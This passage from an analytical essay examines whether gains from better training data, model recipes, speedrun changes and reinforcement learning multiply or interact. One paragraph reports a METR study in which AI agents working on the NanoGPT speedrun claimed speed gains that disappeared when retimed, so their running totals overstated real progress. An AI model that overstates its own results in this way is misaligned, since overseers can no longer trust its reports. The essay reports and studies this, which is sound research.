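Patel and Han may also have averaged each gain over all the partners. The average partner would lie about halfway between old and new, so a steady interaction would mostly cancel out and the product of the two gains should be close to the joint gain. A threefold gap would then point to noise or to the conversion from scores to compute. The four corners of their grid (old with old, old with new, new with old, new with new) are the systems needed to measure the interaction ratio. Converting those four scores into compute on a single curve would show which reading is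 right.

### Adding points and multiplying compute

Patel and Han base their claim of independence on scores. They fitted a model in which each recipe and each text collection adds a fixed number of points, regardless of which recipe and collection are paired. This model explains 88% of the variance in the OLMES score.

Gains that add in points need not multiply in compute. A flattening curve, as in the earlier example, puts the joint gain above the product, and a steepening curve puts it below. Suppose the oldest pairing scores as follows:

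| Compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 1x | 30 |
| 10x | 34 |
| 26x | 38 |
| 100x | 46 |

New data and a new recipe each add 4 points on their own, which is equivalent to using 10 times the compute. Together they add exactly 8 points, raising the score to 38. The old pairing would reach 38 with 26 times the compute, rather than the 100 times expected if the two gains multiplied. The interaction ratio is therefore 0.26, even though the two improvements do not interact when measured in points.

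In this example, the points above 30 grow with the square of the number of tenfold increases. On the same curve, separate gains of 12x and 3.7x would combine to about 17x, close to the 15x implied by Patel and Han's yearly rate. A curve of this shape could therefore explain nearly all of the shortfall, provided Patel and Han measured the separate gains by pairing each new component with a 2019 one.

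Multiple-choice tests can easily have such a curve. A model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing, so the score stays almost flat until the model starts to learn the material. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple looked for the smallest training run at which models trained on most of their data sets beat random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of text, or about 6 × 10^21 operations, some 600 times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment. Scores on easier benchmarks start to rise at smaller budgets, but they can have the same flat stretch.

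The 88% is also weak evidence against an interaction. Suppose that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, that both kinds of improvement accumulate evenly from 2019 to 2025, and that their interaction grows steadily enough to reduce 44x to 15x. An additive model would still explain about 97% of the variance across the 49 pairings, because most of the variance comes from the large difference between old and new data, while the interaction is strongest in the corners of the grid and weak elsewhere. One of those corners pairs the newest recipe with the newest data, which is the combination a forecaster would use.

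### Noise and small models

Each cell of the grid comes from a single seed, the number that sets a model's random starting values and the order of its training data. With one run per cell, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 12% is noise and how much is interaction. Patel and Han acknowledge that benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and they ran multiple seeds elsewhere to make their estimates more precise. *DataDecide* (2025), which also ranks text collections by OLMES score, averages three seeds for each fully trained model.

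Small errors in scores become large errors in compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 4 points, a one-point error changes the estimated gain by a factor of 1.8. The threefold gap is also sensitive to small errors, and would disappear if the two separate yearly rates were each 6% too high and the joint rate 6% too low. The gap is a reason to doubt that the gains multiply, but it is too uncertain to use as a correction factor.

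The joint rate is also lower than other estimates. Ho and colleagues found an eight-month halving time, which is equivalent to 2.8x a year. Epoch AI published one researcher's best guess that software progress, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain, compared with Patel and Han's 15x.

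Part of the difference comes from what the grid leaves out. All seven recipes are transformers, so the grid does not cover the switch from older architectures. It also excludes post-training and leading developers' private methods. Patel and Han did not investigate how well synthetic data, or text generated by models for training, can extend a collection. The researcher whose guess Epoch AI published considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest point in Millidge's case that data drives software progress. The grid could therefore understate the data gain at leading companies, even if it overstates the benefit of filtering for large models.

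### Data filtering with more compute

Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for larger models. A small model does best if it uses its limited capacity on good text, while a large one may be able to learn from poor text without losing much. Their largest budget was about 50 million times smaller than those of the biggest pretraining runs, so even a gradual change with scale could add up to a large difference.

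The Apple experiments cover part of that range. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models with roughly 10^19 to 10^22 operations. Models trained on the top 10% of the text needed 4.7 times less compute to match models trained on the full pool, which had already gone through basic cleaning. The advantage persisted at every scale they tested. But the best fraction to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 operations to 30% at 10^23, which is somewhat more compute than their largest runs used. They did not train repeatedly on the same text, so a shortage of data does not explain this rise.

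*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows a similar pattern in models that learn from images paired with text. Keeping the best 10% of the data worked best when a model saw 32 million examples, and keeping 30% worked best at 640 million.

The gain also depends on the benchmark. In the Apple experiments it ranged from 10.4x on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, to 1.8x on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning. Models trained on text selected to resemble the ten main benchmarks came first on those benchmarks but third on a different set of 39, behind models trained on more broadly selected text. A data multiplier based on benchmarks therefore partly measures how closely the training text resembles the tests. Millidge has the same concern about progress in general, and compares recent models to a child drilled by its parents for one exam.

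Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that filtering eventually becomes harmful. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version, for up to many passes, and measured loss on three cleaner collections of text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw sample than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the raw sample than on any filtered version.

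They also trained models on the raw sample plus extra web documents whose words were in random order. The 330-million-parameter model at first did worse than it did on the raw sample alone, but after enough training it did better, even when there was more scrambled text than ordinary text. The scrambled documents still showed which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model could apparently learn from that.

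Raw text needs much more training to outperform filtered text when the pool of text is larger. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text overtook text selected by a filter called RefinedWeb after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Larger models reached the crossing point sooner. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens and estimated that training on all of it would beat RefinedWeb at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. Their two methods gave similar answers, but both extrapolate from the same experiments to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

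If the estimate is roughly right, filtering still helps at today's compute budgets, but its gain shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1x, at which point filtering hurts. Filtering and compute would therefore overlap, whereas the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute.

Two other studies favour strict filtering, but both give the larger collection only one pass. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes through a strictly filtered collection can beat one pass through a collection ten times larger, at budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports similar results for German text, with gains continuing after seven passes. When Mohri and colleagues let models train repeatedly on the raw text too, it overtook the filtered text. These results are compatible if filtering helps developers whose compute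 is limited relative to the available text and hurts those with compute to spare.

Part of the gain from six years of better data probably grows with compute. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^19 operations needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion would be enough. A run of 10^22 operations needs about 180 billion, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. The larger size of newer collections would therefore matter much more in a bigger experiment than in Patel and Han's, where it would make little difference. The total data gain could rise with compute even as the benefit of strict filtering falls.

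The model gain could also change with scale. Patel and Han argue that newer recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. A small model that trains without trouble on the 2019 recipe gets little of that benefit, so 3.7x may be a poor estimate of the gain from the same changes at 10^26 operations.

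## Training speed records built from many small changes

Patel and Han compared whole recipes, each of which differs from the last in many ways. Public speed contests give a finer record because contributors change only one or a few things at once, then train the whole model again and publish the new time. These contests show how much time many small changes can save together, but not how much each would have saved alone.

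### The NanoGPT speedrun

The modded-NanoGPT speedrun, founded by Keller Jordan, is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. This target comes from a 2024 run in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes. Contributors can change almost anything except the stream of training text, so the contest measures progress in model recipes and engineering but not in data.

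Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's own page, lists the first 21 records, from May 2024 to January 2025. The largest steps among them were:

| Record | Change | Minutes before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43x |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26x |
| 5 | New activation function, extra normalisation, different starting values, padded embeddings | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47x |
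| 6 | Muon's extra work divided among the chips | 15.2 to 13.1 | 1.16x |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, optimizer warm-up, a soft limit on outputs | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32x |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention over limited windows of text | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43x |

These six steps multiply to 5.8x, and all 20 steps up to record 21 multiply to about 15x. By March 2026 the training time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, according to METR's (2026) review of 77 records. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a project at the company Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, for a total speedup of about 35x.

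The early records brought much larger gains than the later ones. Up to record 21, each record made training about 15% faster on average. From there to record 78, the average gain was about 1.3%. Overlap could explain part of this decline, but contributors also began with the easiest large gains. METR found that most of the first 20 records applied or adapted known techniques, while a third of the later ones introduced new ideas.

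In a later study of the contest, METR (2026) found that the average percentage gain and the human effort per record had both held steady since January 2025, with a 1% improvement taking about 16 hours of work. If later changes increasingly duplicated earlier ones, each percent should have taken more work over time. The steady effort is only weak evidence against growing overlap, because the effort figures come from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates.

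### Why the ratios always multiply

Each record is compared with the one before it, as in METR's series of GPT-4 scores, so the ratios multiply to the total by construction, even if the changes interact strongly. METR also groups the records by where their ideas came from, crediting imported ideas with 6.7x, adapted ideas with 3.0x and invented ideas with 1.6x. These multiply to about 32x, which matches the total apart from rounding. This match is also by construction, so it does not test whether the three kinds of idea are independent.

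The gains from several steps clearly depended on their order. Record 6 divided Muon's work among the chips and made training 1.16x faster, but it would have had no effect before record 3 introduced Muon. The speedup credited to Muon also depends on which later changes are counted. The first version gave 1.26x. With the improvements in record 4, the gain was 1.41x, and multiplying by record 6's gain brings it to 1.63x.

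FlexAttention probably shows the opposite effect. Contributors later replaced it with Flash Attention 3, another fast way to compute attention. If Flash Attention 3 had come first, FlexAttention would probably have gained much less than the 1.43x in the table. A removal test on the latest version could not recover that figure either, because that version no longer includes FlexAttention.

Some changes also give a larger percentage gain as the run gets shorter. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by one of the contributors, estimates that loading and indexing data in the background saved 1.5 seconds. If that saving came entirely from a fixed start-up time, the change would have made the original 45-minute run 0.06% faster but would make a 77-second run about 2% faster.

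The list of records also leaves out failures. A change that duplicates the benefit of an earlier one doesn't set a record, so even if most promising ideas overlapped, the list would still contain only changes that helped. METR names this survivorship bias as one of the main difficulties in interpreting the contest.

### Fewer tokens, fewer operations and faster operations

Training time breaks down in the same way as the cost of a task:

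training time = tokens × operations per token × time per operation

Karpathy's version needed 10 billion tokens, and record 21 needed 0.73 billion, 13.7 times fewer. The whole run was about 15 times faster, so the time per token had fallen by a factor of only 1.1, even though contributors had made many engineering improvements by then. Changes that saved tokens but added work to each step, such as Muon and extra embeddings, probably used up most of the time those improvements saved.

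Changes that speed up a calculation without altering its result combined most cleanly. Upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, made the run 1.09x faster. Contributors also wrote faster code for one of Muon's matrix multiplications. Neither change should affect how many tokens the model needs, so the speedup from each should multiply with a gain that only reduces tokens.

Other changes improve one term but worsen another. One contributor removed part of the model's first layer, which reduced the operations per token, but had to add training steps to recover some of the lost quality. Storing numbers with fewer bits made operations faster but slightly raised the loss. According to the project's page, Muon made each token about 1.5x more useful, but it required extra calculation.

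When engineering changes speed up separate parts of a training run, the seconds they save add up, so the combined speedup differs from the product of the individual speedups. Suppose one change saves 20% of the original running time and another saves 10% from a different part of the run. Alone they give speedups of 1.25x and 1.11x, for a product of 1.39x. Together they save 30%, which gives 1.43x. The interaction ratio, the combined speedup divided by the product, is 1.03. It is above 1 even though neither change makes the other save more time.

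The contributor's account of the 2025 records lists 16 changes and estimates how many seconds each one saved. Ten changes to the model and training method saved 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved 9. The sum of 28 seconds is less than the actual fall of roughly 35 to 40 seconds, but the estimates are too rough to show whether the changes interacted. Some submissions included several changes, so the contributor had to divide the credit by judgement.

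### Moving the changes to larger models

Jordan's project page reports one direct attempt to use the speedrun's recipe on a larger model. Contributors scaled up the version of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. The larger model matched that GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Training it cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction, a gain of 2.5x. By the same date, the small model trained 3.4x to 3.75x faster than its baseline, so on a logarithmic scale about 70% of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size.

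The comparison is loose because one figure measures time to a given loss and the other measures cost to a given test score. The comparison also predates most of the records. The small model's training time has since fallen another ninefold, and this experiment does not show how much of that would carry over to a larger model. Jordan expects some changes not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the soft limit on outputs.

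Some later gains depend on details of the hardware. For example, the model uses a small set of adjustable numbers to weight its internal connections, and changing their count from 64 to either 56 or 72 made training noticeably faster. This was apparently because of how the eight chips divided and read those numbers, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit on a different cluster. By contrast, METR notes that the developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted Muon. This shows that Muon works at scale, but not that it still speeds up training by the same multiple.

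Karpathy's nanochat project was designed to test changes across model sizes. It trains a small chat model from scratch, and one setting, depth (the number of layers), determines the model's width, learning rates and training length. Its leaderboard ranks recipes by the time they need to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. To be accepted, a change must work at several depths, not just the one used for the record.

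### Karpathy's automated search

In early 2026 Karpathy had an AI agent search for improvements to nanochat. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 modifications on a 12-layer model over two days and found about 20 that lowered the loss. The improvements were additive and also worked on a 24-layer model. Together they cut the leaderboard time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12x speedup.

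The test on the larger model is the most useful part, because an agent that tries 700 changes will accept some by luck. If none of the changes had any effect but random variation made 3% look helpful, the agent would still keep 21. Changes kept by luck should not speed up a different model, so the 1.12x speedup is fairly good evidence that the package as a whole helps.

The result is much weaker evidence on whether the 20 gains multiply. To produce it, each change would have to make training only 0.6% faster on average. For gains that small, adding percentages and multiplying ratios give almost the same total, so we can't tell from a result this size which is right. To look for overlap, Karpathy would need to test each change by itself on the original model. If the agent tested each change on top of those it had already kept, its results have the same limits as the speedrun's.

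METR's July study found that an AI agent's running total of speed gains can overstate its real progress. METR had several AI models try to improve record 78 of the speedrun. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point when METR timed them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though smaller than their running totals suggested. METR estimated that the project's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

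Prime Intellect, an AI company that also set agents to work on the speedrun, found them very good at tuning and combining existing methods. But they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Karpathy expects leading developers to use a similar approach, in which groups of agents would tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales" (Fortune, 2026). The combined changes would then be measured again at each size, which is safer than multiplying gains found at the smallest.

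### Dividing up a 600-fold cost reduction

In a January 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000 and the cost of beating its CORE score with nanochat at about $73. That is a reduction of roughly 600x in seven years, or 2.5x a year. A later version of the nanochat project page gives a cost of $48, which would make the reduction about 900x. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun, so counting the two projects' gains separately would count some improvements twice.

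Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested a breakdown of the 600x in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Optimizations for a particular setup | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

The factors multiply to exactly 600, but Byrnes chose them to check whether his general picture could account for the total. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar. Doubling the data factor and halving the algorithm factor would give the same total. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and did not check the breakdown in detail.

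Replies to an earlier version challenged the individual factors, including Byrnes's suggestion that optimizations could contribute up to 20x. One commenter, in a reply drafted largely by Claude, pointed out that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed since 2019, a variation of less than 2x. Byrnes accepted these figures but argued that they don't reflect how much engineers have to improve their software just to maintain the same utilisation on larger clusters.

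This can lead forecasters to count one gain twice. In an example from Byrnes, a developer buys more chips, which lowers utilisation from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. If the developer doubled its chips, its usable compute has also doubled, but a forecaster who multiplies the 2x from hardware by 1.5x for the engineers' work gets 3x. Another commenter made a similar point about new chips, whose features are of little use until someone rewrites the software for them.

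The commenters also disagreed with Byrnes about learning algorithms. The commenter who drafted a reply with Claude listed many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and Byrnes raised his estimate of progress since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla's rule, from 3–5x to about 10x. The commenter also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two public model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter saw this as a sign of better methods, but Byrnes answered that DeepMind's much larger collection of books might explain it. Gopher differs from the other models in both methods and training data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

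### How weak baselines inflate the product

The original GPT-2 is a difficult baseline because nobody had tuned it to today's standards. METR cites two estimates of the progress from GPT-2's training in 2019 to the latest speedrun records. Parker Whitfill puts the speedup at 707x on fixed hardware, and Hans Gundlach puts the cost reduction at about 75x. Both find that the number of operations fell at a similar rate, about 1.6x to 1.7x a year, so most of the difference must come from other factors, such as how efficiently the first run used its chips.

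A poorly tuned baseline inflates combined estimates most when several teams compare their work with it. Suppose that better tuning alone would make an old recipe 1.4x faster. Three teams each invent a technique that gives a 1.1x speedup, tune their own version carefully, and compare it with the untuned recipe. Each team reports a 1.54x speedup. A forecaster who multiplies the three results gets 3.7x, but the techniques and the tuning together give only 1.9x, because the gain from tuning should be counted only once. Compared with a well-tuned baseline, the three techniques together give 1.3x.

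The techniques in the example are independent, but they appear to overlap because all three teams included the tuning in their results.

The speedrun shows how much a measured gain depends on the baseline. The run with Muon was 1.26x faster than record 2, which already had a tuned learning rate and rotary position encoding, and 1.81x faster than Karpathy's original version. Reporting 1.81x as the gain from Muon would count record 2's improvements twice. The contest prevents this by requiring each new entry to beat the current record, which contributors have already tuned heavily.

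## Reinforcement learning on stronger and weaker base models

The speed records cover pretraining only. Post-training starts from a pretrained model, called the base model, and the gain from post-training may depend on how good the base model is. A forecaster who multiplies a pretraining gain by a post-training gain assumes there is no such dependence. Researchers have found examples of three ways this assumption can fail. A stronger base model may gain more from post-training (complementarity), it may already have the abilities post-training would add (overlap), or it may be easier to damage, so that more pretraining makes the finished model worse (interference).

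### Learning from checkable answers

Much recent post-training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding problems with tests. Forethought thinks that applying this method to models that reason step by step probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. In each training step, the model attempts 48 problems 16 times each. A checker scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then subtracts each problem's average score from the scores of its 16 attempts. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets a value of 15/16 and the others get −1/16. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text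 of attempts with positive values more likely and the text of those with negative values less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. The number of useful problems in a batch therefore depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures | Useful problems out of 48 |
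|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 39 |
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | 48 |
| 99 in 100 | 15% | 7 |

At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, about 93% of batches contain no success. Better pretraining that raised the rate to 1 in 100 would give the reinforcement learning algorithm about 90 times as many useful problems per batch, making the two strongly complementary. But a model that already succeeds 99% of the time gives the algorithm as few useful problems as one that succeeds 1% of the time. Gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning should therefore complement each other on hard problems and overlap on easy ones.

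Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a weak model can start with the easy ones and improve from there. Developers can also supply correct solutions that the model cannot find itself. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collected more worked solutions for problems the model could not solve, trained the model to imitate them, and used reinforcement learning on a problem only once the model could sometimes solve it.

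### A tenfold gain on some benchmarks

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and used it to calculate each reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain over its likely base model. OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9x over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across all the models and benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

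The gain varies a lot between benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget, it was four times as big on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, reasoning models did essentially no better. They showed little improvement at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that tasks with easily checked answers benefit most, and such tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. The 10x therefore probably overstates the gain on work that is hard to check.

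Even where the gain is large, only about half of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes from training, and the rest comes from letting the model think longer before it answers. If the total gain is 10x, each half is about 3.2x. Ho and Berg got this split by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The two factors multiply to the total by construction, because Ho and Berg had no score for the older Claude model with the same amount of thinking.

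The estimate also rests on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built on. The fitted curve biases it in the other direction, because later models in each family also had better pretraining methods. The curve includes that progress in the effect of compute, so it overstates the effect of compute and understates the reasoning gain. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, rejects this kind of conversion altogether and lists reinforcement learning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

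The models are also early ones. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Developers have spent far more since then, so 10x is a poor guide to the total gain to date. It also doesn't show whether a base model with ten times the pretraining would have gained 10x as well. Testing that requires experiments that vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

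### Stronger bases gain more

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with chess, which even models small enough to train many times can play reasonably well. They pretrained language models on records of human games, then trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Next they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if it found every move of the solution. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters.

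Over the range they tested, each model's score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log10(C / C_ref)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at C_ref, which was higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 at the lowest C_ref and 0.99 at the highest. The second term, g, is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C. It rose with the amount of pretraining data (a correlation of 0.84) and, more weakly, with model size.

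Because g is higher for better-pretrained models, more reinforcement learning widens their lead. If g were the same for every model, the benefits of pretraining and reinforcement learning would add in points. As an invented example, suppose that after the same amount of reinforcement learning, a weak base scores 20 and a strong base scores 30, and that ten times more would add 5 points to the weak base and 8 to the strong one. The strong base with the extra training scores 38. The weak base would need 100 times its original reinforcement-learning compute to reach 30, and about 4,000 times to reach 38. Multiplying the separate gains, 100x from the stronger base and 10x from the extra training, predicts only 1,000x, so the interaction ratio is 4. Any rise in g pushes this ratio above 1 when reinforcement-learning compute is the unit. Converting to pretraining compute could give a different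 ratio, because the relation between pretraining loss and score was curved.

The pattern also depends on puzzle difficulty. Shen and colleagues fitted the equation on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were close to the maximum score and gained less, which looks like overlap. They describe the link between pretraining and g as a local trend that holds only away from saturation.

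They found the same pattern in mathematics, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. They applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to 14 versions of the model, which had been pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The versions pretrained on more tokens scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and also improved faster. They tested only one model size, but the finding makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to chess.

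Shen and colleagues found that the best share of a compute budget to give to reinforcement learning grew with the size of the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter chess model. Starting reinforcement learning early gave worse results, because the extra training couldn't make up for the weaker base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Nobody knows whether the best shares for small chess models apply to large language models, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek used too little.

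At a larger scale, Khatri and colleagues compared two Meta models in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That figure excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model, and the two models differ in design and pretraining as well as size. The result is consistent with complementarity, but a better starting point could also produce it without any interaction between the base model and reinforcement learning.

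For some abilities, reinforcement learning works only if pretraining included relevant examples, but a small share can be enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems. They controlled the number of arithmetic steps in each problem and its setting, such as a zoo or a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 steps in one setting but only two-step problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When two-step problems from the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve harder problems there. When they made up 1%, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 steps.

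This is an extreme case of complementarity. A few two-step examples can't teach a model to solve 20-step problems, and reinforcement learning failed without them, but the combination worked. A test of either one alone would have measured a gain close to 1x.

Forethought thinks gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, partly because small models level off at much lower scores, but it finds no conclusive evidence. It argues that the value of reinforcement learning probably depends mainly on how well the results carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and it knows of no clear, publicly proposed way to measure that. The chess and arithmetic experiments test models on problems much like those used in training, so they don't settle the question either.

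### Mid-training that does part of the job

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text is higher quality or closer to the tasks that follow, such as worked solutions to reasoning problems. If mid-training already teaches what reinforcement learning would have taught, the gains from the two stages overlap.

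Zhang and colleagues tested this with a fixed compute budget. They started with a base model trained on problems of two to ten steps, then used the budget for mid-training, reinforcement learning, or one of three mixtures of the two, always on problems of 11 to 14 steps. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute per problem because the model has to write several attempts. By their formula, one problem with six attempts takes about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of ordinary training.

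On new problems of 11 to 14 steps, mid-training alone or with a little reinforcement learning did better than training that was mostly or entirely reinforcement learning. Giving 20% of the budget to reinforcement learning produced the best single-attempt scores. So for problems like those in the training data, mid-training supplied most of the gain with less compute, and a forecaster who added together the gains measured separately for each stage would probably count some of the improvement twice.

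On problems of 15 to 20 steps, which neither stage had covered, the models with the most reinforcement learning did best. Mid-training still helped, and a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. A mixture can win even if the two stages don't interact, so this result doesn't establish that they complement each other. Suppose each stage adds 10 points with half the budget and 15 with all of it. Splitting the budget evenly would then add 20 points without any interaction. To measure the interaction, Zhang and colleagues would also need a model that had received the full amount of both stages.

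Public models provide better evidence that mid-training prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Researchers noticed that Alibaba's Qwen models improved much more under reinforcement learning than Meta's Llama models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Wang and others mid-trained Llama models on structured reasoning data, then got reinforcement-learning results comparable to those of stronger Qwen models. The mid-trained models should have had less to gain from reinforcement learning if the reasoning data had merely replaced it.

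### Redundant fixes in a training recipe

Improvements to reinforcement learning itself can also overlap. Khatri and colleagues ran an unusually good test of this, measuring several changes first by adding each to a basic recipe and later by removing each from the finished one.

They describe each training run with an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after compute C, and R0 is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves.

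One change, calculating the model's final outputs with more numerical precision, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when added to the basic recipe. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model. A new loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates, also raised the ceiling substantially when added, but switching back to the old one in the finished recipe left the ceiling about the same and made the run less efficient. The interaction ratio implies that a change overlaps with the others if adding it helps much more than removing it hurts. Other parts of the finished recipe had apparently already removed most of the instability that the extra precision was meant to fix.

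The comparison is imperfect because the addition tests used shorter runs and each ceiling has an error of about 0.02, judging by three repeats of the finished recipe. The drop from a gain of 0.09 to almost nothing is still well outside that error. But removing the extra precision from the finished recipe did make results worse on the larger Llama 4 Scout, so the amount of overlap between two fixes can change with the base model.

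Ceilings cause another problem for anyone who wants to multiply these gains. Solving the equation for compute gives

C = C_mid × [(R − R0)/(A − R)]^(1/B)

As the target score R approaches the ceiling A, the compute required grows without limit. The compute-equivalent gain of the higher-precision recipe therefore depends on the target score and can't be expressed as a single factor. The gain is finite at scores below 0.52 but infinite at 0.55, because a recipe with a ceiling of 0.52 can never reach that score.

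The ceilings are hard to measure. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, far beyond most budgets. Its simpler straight-line fits reliably predicted mathematics results at up to twice the compute used to make the fit, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Forecasts over several orders of magnitude of compute go far beyond that range.

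### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

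The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

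| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average, one attempt | Average chance of solving within 100 attempts |
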